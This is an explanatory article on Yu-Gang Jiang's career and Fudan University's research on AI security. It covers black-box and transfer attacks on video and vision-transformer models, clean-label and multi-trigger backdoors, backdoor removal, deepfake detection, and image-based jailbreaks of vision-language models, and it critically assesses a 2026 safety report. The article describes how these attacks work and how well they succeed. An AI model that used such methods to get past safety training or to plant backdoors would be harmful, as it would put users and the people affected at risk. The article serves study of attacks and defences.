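# Yu-Gang Jiang and Fudan University's research on large-model safety and trustworthy AI

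## Jiang's career and the basic ideas of trustworthy AI

Yu-Gang Jiang (姜育刚) is a computer scientist and a vice-president at Fudan University in Shanghai. His field is computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images and video. For roughly the first ten years of his career, he worked on getting computers to recognise what happens in a video. His group still does that, but it also studies how vision models, and more recently language models and robots, fail when someone deliberately attacks them. This second subject is usually called trustworthy AI.

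### From video retrieval to AI security

According to Fudan University's profile *姜育刚 JIANG, Yugang*, Jiang received a doctorate in computer science from City University of Hong Kong in 2010 and has been a professor at Fudan since 2011. According to a biography from a 2024 book by Jiang and his colleague Zuxuan Wu, which the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln reproduces, he also worked at Columbia University in New York for three years before moving to Fudan. The biography doesn't name his post, and the Fudan profile doesn't mention Columbia. He would have started there in about 2008, so the job and the doctorate must have overlapped. This is consistent with a 2008 paper, listed in Academic Influence's *Yugang Jiang*, that merged Columbia's set of visual concept detectors with the Hong Kong group's.

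At Columbia, Jiang worked on video retrieval, which means finding the clips in a large collection that show a given thing. Teams in this field tested their systems at TRECVID, an evaluation that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs. One task in 2010 was to find clips of complex events, and Columbia University's *TRECVID2010 Multimedia Event Detection (MED) System* mentions web video indexing and intelligence analysis among the possible uses. Jiang, Zeng and colleagues (2010), in *Columbia-UCF TRECVID2010 Multimedia Event Detection*, combined several types of feature with detectors for contextual concepts and a method for matching clips over time. Their results were the best of 45 submissions. Existing video collections were too small or too uniform, so Jiang, Ye and colleagues, in *Consumer Video Understanding*, released a database of 9,317 web videos in 20 categories,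 such as baseball and parades, and compared human with machine performance. Jiang kept up the Columbia connection after moving to Fudan. A survey of video event recognition by Jiang, Bhattacharya and colleagues lists his address at Fudan and includes Columbia's Shih-Fu Chang as a co-author.

Jiang founded the Fudan Vision and Learning Laboratory at Fudan. Its *About Us* page lists mobile video search and the detection of defects in high-speed railway infrastructure as applications of the lab's research. Jiang was dean of computer science from 2018 to 2021. In December 2023 he became vice-president, with a seat on the standing committee of the university's Party committee. Since 2025 he has also been dean of the College of Intelligent Robotics and Advanced Manufacturing. Fudan also opened an Institute of Trustworthy Embodied Artificial Intelligence that year (Jin, *Shanghai's Fudan University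 Sets Up New Embodied AI Institute*, 2025).

His honours include the first Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) China Rising Star Award in 2014 and a second-class National Natural Science Award in 2023, and he is a fellow of the engineering society IEEE. Some of the recent honours are for his older line of work. The ACM made him a Distinguished Member in December 2025 for large-scale video analysis, according to the Fudan Vision and Learning Laboratory's *News*. For 2026, the laboratory reports a Ho Leung Ho Lee Foundation award in February, a national innovation certificate in May, and a first prize from Shanghai in July for its work on on-device perception and interaction.

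By April 2019, Jiang's listed fields included the security of AI systems. Hunan University's talk notice *视频内容识别* (2019) names it alongside multimedia information processing and computer vision, although the talk itself covered video algorithms, datasets and applications. That year, he and several co-authors published attacks on video recognition models. Fudan's current profile lists "Trustworthy General Artificial Intelligence" third.

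Work on video recognition leads naturally to work on trustworthy AI. A video search engine that misses a parade does little harm, but a railway inspection system that misses a crack may do a great deal, and some uploaders want to get banned clips past a filter. The two subjects are also linked technically, because image and video models have much in common and a weakness in one can carry over to the other. The bibliography dblp lists a 2024 paper on this, *Adaptive Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks From Images to Videos*, by Zhipeng Wei, Jingjing Chen, Zuxuan Wu and Jiang.

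Jiang's three most regular collaborators in this area are Jingjing Chen, Zuxuan Wu and Xingjun Ma. Chen, like Jiang, took her doctorate at City University of Hong Kong, and she came to Fudan in 2019. Her team works on robust multimedia analysis, and she received the Rising Star Award from the ACM's multimedia group (ACM SIGMM, 2024), as Jiang had in 2015. Wu came from the University of Maryland and Facebook AI and is mainly a video researcher, listing video understanding, video generation and efficient architectures as current interests. Ma, who did a doctorate at the University of Melbourne and taught at Deakin University, is the security specialist of the three and works on both attacks and defences.

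Author order on the papers gives some idea of who does what. Jiang is first author of the Columbia papers. On the later safety papers his name is usually last or near the end, where computer vision papers tend to put the senior supervisor. He is fifth of six on *NAP-Tuning*, a 2026 paper about robust vision-language models listed by the Fudan Vision and Learning Laboratory. His lab had twenty papers at a single 2026 conference, so he can hardly have run the experiments himself, and the results should not be treated as his alone.

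### What "trustworthy" means

The group calls a model trustworthy if it is secure, robust, explainable and fair, and protects private data. A model can have some of these properties without the others. Most of the group's safety work is about security and robustness, or whether a model still does its job when the input is hostile or someone has tampered with the training data.

Alignment, in the sense of giving a system the right goals, is a different problem from robustness. The railway camera's designers wanted it to flag cracks and trained it to do so. An attacker who hides a crack by altering the picture doesn't change that goal but exploits a flaw in how the model computes its answer. A system could also withstand every known manipulation and still work towards something its makers never intended, which a test of robustness would not detect.

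The two problems occur together in chatbots. Developers use alignment methods to train a language model to refuse certain requests, and attackers then look for wording that gets round the refusal. Research like Fudan's measures how often the attackers succeed. It provides less information about how the model behaves when nobody is attacking it. Much of the group's survey "Safety at Scale" is also about attacks and defences.

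### Attacks by what the attacker controls

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed in a small way to make a model get it wrong. The model is already trained, and the attacker cannot alter it. Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's internals, including its weights, which are the numbers set during training. In a black-box attack, the attacker can see only the outputs, which may be a list of probabilities or just a label.

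Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made to fool one model also fools another. A black-box attacker, who cannot see the target model's weights, can therefore build an example on a substitute model whose weights are available and then try it on the target.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model, usually through its training data, and activates with a chosen trigger. For example, an attacker might add photographs with a small yellow square in one corner to a training set, all labelled "no defect". The model may then do well on every ordinary test and still label any picture with the yellow square "no defect". The attacker therefore acts twice, planting the backdoor before or during training and triggering it when the model is in use.

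A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safety training should make it refuse. As with an adversarial example, the attacker acts only after training. But the attacker normally doesn't have to keep changes to the input small, and may write three pages of role-play or put the request inside an image.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | When | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | The input, within a small limit | After training | A wrong answer |
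| Backdoor | Usually some of the training data, later the trigger | Before or during training, then in use | Normal behaviour until the trigger appears |
| Jailbreak | The input, usually with no limit on the change | After training | Output that the model should refuse |

The standard measure for all of these is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its aim. For an adversarial example, researchers can compare the model's answer with the correct label, but for a jailbreak, a person or another model has to judge whether the reply was harmful. Two papers can also report very different figures for the same weakness if they define an attempt differently. If a jailbreak works one time in ten and the tries are independent, its success rate is 10 per cent per try, but about 65 per cent if the attacker gets ten tries and needs only one to work.

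### The adversarial problem as a formula

For images, the search for an adversarial example has a compact form:

**maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i**

Here x is the image, written as a list of numbers, y is its correct label, f is the model and δ is the change the attacker adds. L is the loss, a number that is large when the model's answer is far from the correct one. The condition on the right limits the change in each of the image's values to at most ε, which is how researchers usually define "slightly". This limit roughly approximates what people can notice. A sticker on a road sign exceeds it, but might fool a model just as well.

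An attacker leaves the model's weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower the same loss on fixed images. With white-box access, the attacker can compute the gradient, which shows whether increasing each value in the image would raise or lower the loss. The simplest attack then moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Stronger attacks take many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and keeping the total change within the limit.

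None of these methods is sure to find the true maximum for a deep network, so a failed attack may mean that the model is robust or only that the search was poor. *Imbalanced gradients* (2024), which dblp lists under Ma, Jiang and four co-authors, is about one way a poor search can make a model seem more robust than it is.

An invented example shows why tiny changes can matter so much. Suppose a railway inspection system uses a linear classifier, the simplest type there is: it multiplies every value in the picture by a weight, adds up the results and reports a crack if the total is above zero. The picture has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, so 150,528 values, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights have an average absolute size of 0.01. An attacker now moves every value by 1/255, a single step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, down where the weight is positive and up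 where it is negative. Each move lowers the score by a minute amount, but all of them push the same way:

**150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9**

No one would see the difference. Yet if the score is the logarithm of the odds, as it is in logistic regression, a drop of 5.9 is enough to take the classifier from 95 per cent confident that there is a crack to 95 per cent confident that there is none. (A value that is already at 0 or 1 can't move any further, so on a real picture the attacker would get slightly less.)

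Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each value moves up or down at random, most of the effects cancel, and with weights of equal size the score typically shifts by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less than in the worst case. A model can therefore cope well with grainy pictures and still be easy to attack. The worst-case shift is smaller when an image has fewer values. On a grey image of 28 × 28 pixels, with the same average weight, it would be only 0.03.

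Deep networks are nonlinear, but they often behave almost linearly when their input changes very slightly. A common explanation of adversarial examples is based on this behavior.

A black-box attacker, who doesn't have the model's weights, can estimate the gradient directly by changing each value slightly, one at a time, and observing the output. This takes one query for each of the picture's 150,528 values, plus one for the unaltered picture. A video clip of 16 such frames has about 2.4 million values, so an attacker on a video model must either estimate the gradient with far fewer queries or skip the estimate and rely on transfer.

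## Adversarial examples, backdoors and deepfakes in image and video models

In 2019, Fudan researchers reduced the number of queries needed to estimate a video model's gradient. In 2021, they used no queries and relied on adversarial examples transferring from image models to video models.

### Video models

A video clip has far more pixel values than an image, and its frames are linked in time. A video model can learn from movement as well as from each frame's appearance, so noise that corrupts each frame separately may leave the movement intact.

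Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, presented what they believed was the first black-box attack on video models. Linxi Jiang is the first of the five authors, and Yu-Gang Jiang is the last and the corresponding author. The attacker sees only the model's top label and its probability. The attack, V-BAD, runs each frame through image models with public weights and works out a change that would disturb their internal features. It divides this change into a grid of 8 × 8 patches per frame. It then queries the video model with different mixtures of the patches to estimate how much of each to use and with which sign, changes the clip by one small step, and repeats the process. A 32-frame clip of 224 × 224 pixels has about 4.8 million values but only 2,048 patches, so the attack has far less to estimate.

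The team tested V-BAD on two video models and three datasets of human actions, with a cap of 300,000 queries per clip. When the goal was any wrong label, the attack always succeeded, after 197 to 3,642 queries on average. Forcing a particular wrong label took 34,260 to 84,294 queries and worked at least 93 per cent of the time. Forcing a particular label is harder because the attacker sees only the top label's probability. V-BAD therefore starts from a clip that already has the desired label and gradually makes it look like the original while keeping that label on top.

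The attack worked even though its gradient estimate had a cosine similarity of only about 0.005 to the true gradient, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, because even a slight match adds up over millions of values. In a smaller test, replacing the image models' suggestions with random ones raised the number of queries from about 50,000 to 107,000. In *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2019), Zhipeng Wei, Jingjing Chen, Jiang and four others then reduced queries by more than 28 per cent in attacks that did not aim for a particular label, by altering only selected frames and regions.

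Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*, took the video model out of the process entirely. Their attacker has only image models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The attack treats each frame separately and solves this problem:

**minimise cos(g(x + δ), g(x)) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i**

Here x is the frame, δ is the added change and g(x) is the list of numbers, or features, that a middle layer of the image model produces. The attack chooses δ within the limit to make the altered frame's features as different as possible from the original's. It needs no label, which is useful because an ImageNet model has no category for an action like throwing a baseball.

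The attack fooled six video models in 77.88 per cent of attempts on the Kinetics-400 dataset and 65.68 per cent on UCF-101 when it used four image models together. With just one of the four, ResNet-101, it averaged 75 per cent on Kinetics-400 and 62 per cent on UCF-101. The choice of image model mattered more than the number of models, since the attack succeeded only 39 per cent of the time on UCF-101 with the much smaller SqueezeNet.

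The attack doesn't use motion, so its success suggests that these video models relied heavily on how single frames looked, although noise in the frames could also have disrupted how the models processed motion. The attack did less well where motion mattered more. On Kinetics-400, which has richer motion than UCF-101, it was less effective than attacks built on a video model that captures motion well. The percentages here are for video models from 2021 or earlier.

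### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches, typically 196, and uses attention to set how much each patch draws on the others. Before transformers, most image models were convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters. Many transfer attacks designed for convolutional networks worked poorly on transformers. One, which disrupts the regions that different convolutional networks all rely on, fooled transformers less than 4 per cent of the time.

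In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021), Wei, Chen and colleagues, with two co-authors from the University of Maryland, designed an attack for this new architecture. They treated poor transfer as a kind of overfitting, in which noise optimised against one source model may exploit quirks that no other model shares.

Their first idea was to leave attention out of the gradient. In simplified form, an attention layer computes Z′ = A · Z · W, where Z holds the features of the patches, A the attention weights and W a matrix fixed in training. A itself depends on Z, so a small change in Z has two effects:

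**dZ′ = A · dZ · W + dA · Z · W**

The dZ term describes how the patches' content changes while attention stays fixed, and the dA term describes how attention shifts. The attack drops the dA term from its gradient, although the model still computes attention as usual. Attention is highly specific to each model, so noise tuned to shift it works mainly on the source model. Dropping the dA term also makes the noise in one patch less dependent on the noise in the others, and earlier research had linked such dependence to poor transfer.

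The second idea was to perturb a random 130 of the 196 patches at each of the attack's ten steps. The noise in each patch then has to work alongside many different combinations of other patches. The reasoning is the same as in dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it doesn't depend too much on any of them.

In a test with one source model, a standard attack fooled other transformers 27 per cent of the time. Three changes each raised this rate on their own: random patches to 35 per cent, ignoring attention to 42, and a term that rewards a larger overall change within the limit to 38. Together they raised it to 59 per cent. Across four source models, the full attack averaged 58.67 per cent, 6.4 percentage points above the best earlier method's 52.28. The 15.86 per cent improvement in the paper's introduction is a relative gain, averaged over comparisons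 with two earlier methods.

The noise also fooled ordinary convolutional networks 43 per cent of the time, and those trained to resist such attacks 22 per cent of the time. Wei and colleagues inferred that transformers and convolutional networks may differ less than people had assumed. This seems right for faint noise spread over the whole picture, but it doesn't extend to every kind of attack. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021), noise confined to one 16 × 16 pixel patch fooled other models at most 2.2 per cent of the time.

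### Are small pixel changes a realistic threat?

One objection to this research is that few real attackers would use its methods. Someone who wants to hide a crack from a camera can cover it up, and someone who uploads a banned clip can crop or mirror it, because neither needs the change to be invisible. V-BAD also assumes that the target returns a probability and accepts a very large number of nearly identical queries. At ten queries a second, 84,294 queries would take more than two hours.

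Part of this objection has weakened. V-BAD needs far fewer queries when the attacker will accept any wrong label, and the image-to-video attack needs none. An uploader also controls every pixel of the file, unlike someone standing in front of a camera. Small pixel changes are therefore a plausible way to get past a video filter, although websites usually recompress uploads, which may remove some of those changes.

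Researchers can also reply that the attacks are worth studying even if nobody uses them, because they show what a model relies on. For example, ordinary accuracy figures would not have shown the image-to-video result, that attacks built on still-image features could do so much damage to action recognition. In the transformer experiments, noise transferred better when the attack ignored attention, which suggests that much of the weakness the models share lies in how they represent patches.

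The diagnosis is only a rough measurement, though. Average success against the same eight transformers was 26 per cent with the standard attack and 59 per cent with the full one, so the figure depends on the attack as much as on the models. The noise also shows that a model responds to something people overlook, but not what that something is. The reply justifies these attacks as experiments on models, but it gives little indication of how often a deployed system will fail.

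### Backdoors

The simplest backdoors, like the yellow square, need false labels, which anyone who checks the training data may notice. In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker alters only examples that already have the right label. This is harder because the model can learn the class from the normal content instead of the trigger.

In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020) found that an existing clean-label method for images worked in only 1.1 per cent of attempts on UCF-101 videos, while their own method worked in 82.2 per cent. They trained a clean model and searched for a 20 × 20 pixel pattern that pushed clips from every other class towards the target class. They then took 30 per cent of the target class's clips, about 0.3 per cent of the training data, added faint noise to make the real content harder to learn from, and put the pattern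 in a corner of each clip.

The poisoning may not account for all of the 82.2 per cent success rate, because the pattern already pushes a clean model towards the target class. But poisoning clearly accounts for much of it, since success dropped sharply when the team poisoned less than a fifth of the class. A defence that looks for outliers in the training data removed 28 of 30 poisoned clips, but Neural Cleanse, which inspects the finished model, did not detect the backdoor.

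The attacker in this study needed the training data and knowledge of the model's architecture. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) later built a clean-label backdoor for images using only examples of the target class, and found that it worked even with a trigger in the physical world. The objection about invisible pixel changes is weaker here because the trigger can be something a camera captures.

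Several of the same researchers also worked on defence. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, set out to remove a backdoor from a finished model without knowing the trigger. Their main tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and gave the defender 500 clean images. The method has three steps:

1. The defender changes the model's weights to increase its error on the clean images, until it does no better than guessing. The images don't contain the trigger, so this mostly damages the neurons for normal recognition and spares those for the backdoor. The damaged model tends to give every picture the backdoor's target label, which reveals the target.
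2. The defender freezes the damaged weights and gives each filter, a larger unit that groups many weights, a multiplier between 0 and 1. Training on the same 500 images then adjusts only the multipliers, to win back as much accuracy as possible.
3. Filters whose multipliers have fallen close to zero are the suspects. The defender removes them from the original, undamaged model, stopping before accuracy on clean images drops too far.

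The method depends on making fine changes in step 1 and coarse ones in step 2. If step 2 could adjust individual neurons, it would undo step 1 without exposing the backdoor neurons. Li and colleagues argue that with only coarse control, the network reuses the backdoor neurons to make up for lost clean features, which exposes them. In their experiments, versions that used the same level of detail in both steps hardly affected the backdoor.

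Over twelve attacks, the method cut average attack success from 96.34 to 5.03 per cent, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 93.54 to 92.18 per cent. For one simple backdoor, removing 41 neurons cut success from 100 to 0.2 per cent. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), an older defence that removes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, left average success at 56 per cent in the same tests. The newer method is less effective on lightweight networks and when the attacker has poisoned 1 per cent of the data or less. With 5,000 clean images instead of 500, accuracy fell below 30 per cent for some attacks, possibly because the method removed healthy neurons.

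Those tests planted one backdoor at a time. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, planted ten different triggers in one model, each in 1 per cent of the training data. When all ten led to the same label, they worked 98.5 per cent of the time on average, and the model's accuracy on clean pictures barely fell. The researchers then tried five methods of removing the backdoors in three set-ups, in which the triggers led to one shared label, to the next class in the list, or to random labels.

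| Removal method | Attack success left, one shared label | Next class | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 82% | 88% |
| Fine-tuning | 80% | 70% | 86% |
| Fine-pruning | 65% | 64% | 80% |
| Neural attention distillation | 31% | 54% | 63% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 10% | 68% | 79% |
| Anti-backdoor model | 24% | 49% | 68% |

Many defences assume that a backdoor creates a shortcut to one class. Neural Cleanse, for instance, looks for a class that is unusually easy to reach by changing the input. If every class has a shortcut, none stands out. The table suggests that the number of target labels matters at least as much as the number of triggers, because adversarial neuron pruning worked fairly well against ten triggers when they shared a target label, but not when they led to different labels.

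Removing one known trigger therefore doesn't show that a model is clean. This also applies to the group's own 2023 method, though it is less clear how badly that method is affected. The introduction to the multi-trigger paper lists it among the methods that fail, but the removal experiments don't include it. Its unlearning step was the best of the four detectors in the study, and in preliminary tests, combining unlearning with a removal method reduced attack success to 3 per cent or less. The order of the attacks also matters. When the researchers added the triggers one after another, retraining each time, later triggers often overwrote earlier ones. The first trigger's success rate fell from 92 per cent to 41 per cent after the second was added, and to 2 per cent after the third.

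### Deepfakes

Deepfake detectors can fail on fakes that differ from those in their training data, even when no one has poisoned that data or added adversarial noise to the fakes. In 2020, most deepfake datasets came from laboratories, where researchers used a few popular programs to swap faces in videos of volunteers or clips from YouTube.

Zi, Chang and colleagues (2020) collected the fakes in *WildDeepfake* from the internet instead. Jiang is the last of the five authors. The team searched video-sharing sites for "deepfake" and gathered more than 1,200 videos. They discarded older kinds of face manipulation and any video whose original they couldn't find, which left 707. Three trained annotators labelled the face sequences, and the team removed those on which the annotators disagreed. The final dataset has 7,314 sequences, 3,805 real and 3,509 fake, with about 1.18 million face images.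 The team meant it to supplement larger collections such as the Deepfake Detection Challenge dataset, which has about 100,000 fake videos.

Detectors had achieved excellent results on laboratory fakes. XceptionNet, for example, was right 99.26 per cent of the time on one set of uncompressed videos, though its accuracy fell to 81 per cent on low-quality versions. Another detector, Face X-ray, scored 0.99 on one laboratory dataset but 0.81 on two others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zi and colleagues found that detectors which did well on the laboratory datasets did poorly on WildDeepfake, and wrote that performance "can decrease drastically". They also proposed detectors that give more weight to key areas such as the eyes, nose and mouth.

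The way the videos were collected affects how to interpret the result. The search found fakes that their uploaders had called deepfakes, so it probably missed many that were meant to deceive. The fakes were also well made, which would make them harder to detect than the average deepfake online.

Later studies reached similar conclusions. In *Deepfake Videos in the Wild*, Pu, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2021) gathered 1,869 videos from YouTube and Bilibili and found that existing detectors were not ready for real-world use. *Towards Understanding of Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2023) collected 2,000 videos from four platforms and found that research datasets lacked the newest kinds of deepfake.

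*Towards Real-World Deepfake Detection* (October 2025) describes a dataset of more than 60,000 forged images and 1,000 videos, which the researchers made with nine commercial online services. They also simulated the effects of spreading fakes on social networks, and concluded that existing detectors were of "limited practicality". The dataset represents the tools now on sale better than it represents what people post. Even so, five years after WildDeepfake, a detector's score on laboratory fakes was still a poor guide to how well it would work outside the laboratory.

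## Jailbreaks, safety tests and internal features of large models

By 2024, the group was also using adversarial images to attack vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. In these attacks, the attacker wants the model to comply with a harmful request rather than mislabel a picture.

### Images as a second way in

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that images open new routes for jailbreaks because pixel values vary almost continuously, while text is made of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words). An attacker can adjust every pixel slightly at once, in whichever direction helps, but can only edit a text prompt by swapping one whole token for another.

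The way developers build these models adds to the problem. MiniGPT-4, an early open model, uses a small layer to convert an image encoder's output into the form in which the language model receives words. Its designers left the language model unchanged when they attached the encoder, so anything it had learned about refusing requests came from text.

In *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) used white-box access to MiniGPT-4 to optimise an image and a short string of text together. An attacker could attach the same pair to any request. The team tested it on 100 harmful requests that they hadn't used in the optimisation, read the replies themselves, and found that it worked 96 per cent of the time. An existing text-only attack reached 50 per cent and an image-only version of their own attack 89 per cent, so the image accounted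 for most of the attack's success.

MiniGPT-4 was a weak target, though, and complied with 37 per cent of the requests without any attack. The pair also transferred poorly to other models. Wang and colleagues think this is because the pair looks close to gibberish, which different models interpret differently.

*IDEATOR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses one vision-language model to attack another without access to the target's weights. The attacking model writes a prompt and a description of a picture, an image generator draws the picture, and the target answers. The attacking model then reads the answer and revises its attempt. It can follow seven lines of attack for three rounds each, which makes 21 attempts per request. Jiang is the last of the paper's nine authors, as he is of the six on the white-box study.

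The attack succeeded against MiniGPT-4 for 94 of 100 harmful requests, compared with 35 when the team sent the requests without it. But a single attempt worked for only 45, and most of the remaining gain came from retries. A fair comparison would have given the plain requests 21 tries as well. The results on other models are better evidence. Image-text pairs made against MiniGPT-4 worked 82 per cent of the time on LLaVA, compared with 7 per cent for plain requests. The rates were 88 and 12 per cent on InstructBLIP, and 75 and 16 per cent on Chameleon.

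The team then used the method to build VLJailbreakBench, a fixed set of 3,654 image-text pairs on 12 safety topics. They tested 11 models from early 2025 or before on the harder part. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 19.65 per cent, and most often against GPT-4o mini, at 72.21 per cent. GPT-4o mini came last partly because the team had kept pairs that had already worked on it. The team also used Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to help write the attacks and to judge all the answers, although it was one of the models tested. The ranking in *IDEATOR* is therefore less reliable than the paper's broader finding that every model tested was vulnerable.

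### A defence that cleans the input

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *BlueSuffix*, tried to block such attacks without changing the target model or seeing its weights. Jiang is again the last of six authors. Every input goes through three steps before it reaches the target:

1. A diffusion model adds noise to the picture and then removes it, which tends to erase fine adversarial changes.
2. A language model, GPT-4o in the main tests, rewrites the text in more detail while keeping its meaning. This often makes a disguised request easier for the target to recognise.
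3. A much smaller language model, GPT-2, adds a short suffix that works as a hint or reminder.

The first two parts are ready-made. The team trained the third by reinforcement learning, with this objective:

**maximise E[R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)] over π**

π is the suffix generator, and y is the target's answer to the cleaned input with the suffix attached. R(y) is 1 if a judge model classifies the answer as harmless and 0 if not, and E is the average over the generator's suffixes. The KL term measures how much the generator differs from the original GPT-2, π₀, and β sets the penalty for this difference, which helps stop the generator from repeating the same few phrases.

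The team trained the generator on LLaVA's answers to one attack, which combines an altered image with rewritten text. The full defence cut that attack's success rate from 61.02 to 4.65 per cent on LLaVA and from 62.26 to 9.37 per cent on MiniGPT-4. Four other attacks, which altered only the image or only the text, never succeeded against it. On a different collection of harmful requests, the success rate on LLaVA fell from 80.20 to 7.05 per cent. On the commercial model Gemini 1.5 Flash, the full defence cut the rate from about 41 per cent to under 0.5, but this was little better than a safety instruction alone, which cut it to about 2.

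A refusal always earns the full reward, so training could favour suffixes that make the target refuse everything. That doesn't seem to have happened, since the share of satisfactory answers to 500 harmless prompts fell only from 81.60 to 78.00 per cent.

A more serious weakness is that GPT-4o rewrote the prompts, supplied the reward and judged the results, apart from a smaller check with a toxicity classifier. The generator therefore learned to produce what GPT-4o rated as safe. The team also tested an attacker who knew the whole defence and rebuilt the attack on the defence's output, but this raised the attack's success rate only from 4.65 to 5.64 per cent. They tested only one such method, and Zhao and colleagues accept that more advanced attacks may get through.

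### The January 2026 safety report

Most of the models in these studies were small and open, but for *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro …*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested some of the leading models of the time. Jiang is the last of 21 authors. The first version, from 15 January, covered five models that answer in text (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast) and two that generate images (Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5).

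The figures here come from the seven-model version; the next day's revision omits Doubao 1.8. If the other scores stayed the same, the change most affects Qwen3-VL, which moves up to third on the text benchmarks but becomes the least safe model under text attacks.

The text tests had four parts. The first used five existing benchmarks of harmful or biased prompts. The second applied 30 known jailbreak methods to 100 harmful requests. The third covered 18 languages. The fourth measured compliance with the EU AI Act, Singapore's principles for AI in finance, and a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST. The team also ran benchmarks and attacks that combined images with text. The table gives the safe rate, which is the share of responses judged safe, and the last column gives the compliance rate.

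| Model | Text benchmarks | Text attacks | Image-and-text benchmarks | Image-and-text attacks | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.59% | 54.26% | 92.14% | 97.24% | 90.22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.06% | 41.17% | 82.53% | 75.44% | 73.54% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.09% | 31.43% | 72.04% | 58.68% | 64.58% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.19% | 33.42% | 83.32% | 78.89% | 77.11% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.60% | 46.39% | 67.97% | 68.34% | 45.97% |

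Every model did much worse under text attacks. Attacks that adapted over several turns were the most effective, while fixed templates such as role-play had limited success. Ma and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 withstood all 30 methods for 6 per cent of requests, Grok for 4 per cent, Gemini for 2 per cent, and the other two models for none.

This worst-case figure is very sensitive to judging errors, because one mistaken verdict in 30 makes a request count as a failure. If judges wrongly flagged 5 per cent of safe answers, independently of one another, even a perfectly safe model would pass on only about 21 per cent of requests. The paper also conflicts with Ma and colleagues' project page, which still covers seven models. The page puts worst-case safety at 82 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 12 per cent for Doubao, while the paper puts it at 6 per cent and 0 per cent. Neither set of figures is safe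 to rely on until the team explains the difference.

The judge model classed an average of 80.76 per cent of GPT-5.2's answers under attack as refusals but only 54.26 per cent as safe, so it must have classed at least a quarter as both refusals and unsafe. Ma and colleagues point out that a model can refuse and then give harmful content anyway, but the judge may also have wrongly classed some genuine refusals as unsafe.

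### How far the rankings hold

One Qwen model filtered easy prompts out of the text benchmarks, and another, Qwen3Guard, judged most of the answers. Qwen3-VL was also one of the models ranked. This doesn't necessarily favour Qwen3-VL, because removing prompts that are easy for one Qwen model leaves those that related models are more likely to get wrong.

BBQ, a benchmark whose questions invite stereotyped answers, may be an example. Qwen3-VL scored 45 per cent on it and Gemini 3 Pro 99. Six earlier models from other companies scored between 93 and 99 per cent in Stanford University's tests, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), so the filtered questions were probably much harder than usual. Without BBQ, Qwen3-VL would move into second place on the text benchmarks, with an average of 88.99 per cent, ahead of Gemini's 85.32 and only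 a point behind GPT-5.2's.

Ma and colleagues' statement in the abstract that all models "remain highly vulnerable under adversarial testing" is right for text but not for images with text, where GPT-5.2's safe rate was higher under attack (97.24 per cent) than on the ordinary benchmarks (92.14 per cent). In the body of the paper, they acknowledge GPT-5.2 as an exception and describe pronounced degradation in all the other models, but Grok's average also rose slightly.

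The difference probably comes from the tests. The text attacks included methods that adapt to the model's answers, while the image-and-text attacks used fixed collections of prompts, including VLJailbreakBench. GPT-5.2 responded safely to 98.54 per cent of the harder VLJailbreakBench prompts and Doubao to 41.72 per cent, so the collection can still distinguish between models. But it doesn't measure what an attacker could achieve by adapting to GPT-5.2. This is a general limit of fixed tests, which the group's survey also criticises.

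Grok 4.1 Fast ranked last in three of the table's five columns, and Ma and colleagues describe its "broad-spectrum weakness", but it ranked second under text attacks, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. Its low benchmark scores show that it often answered plainly harmful requests, but they didn't predict how it would compare with other models under attack.

Tests by the technology company Cisco also suggest that rankings depend on the type of attack and on a model's settings. On Cisco's proprietary problems, attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 18.10 per cent of the time in a single turn and 73.35 per cent over several turns. Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks by 44.83 percentage points.

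Unlike the other tests, the language test had the models judge whether other people's prompts and responses were safe, as a content moderator would, so the scores don't show how safely the models themselves answer in 18 languages. On a standard dataset, the models scored between 0.81 and 0.85 out of 1 for recognising harmful prompts. On a private dataset based on regional rules, their scores for judging responses ranged from 0.22 for Doubao to 0.65 for GPT-5.2. The paper also lists Grok's overall multilingual score as 45.97 per cent. This looks like a copying error, since it is identical to Grok's compliance score and Grok's four language results average 61.75.

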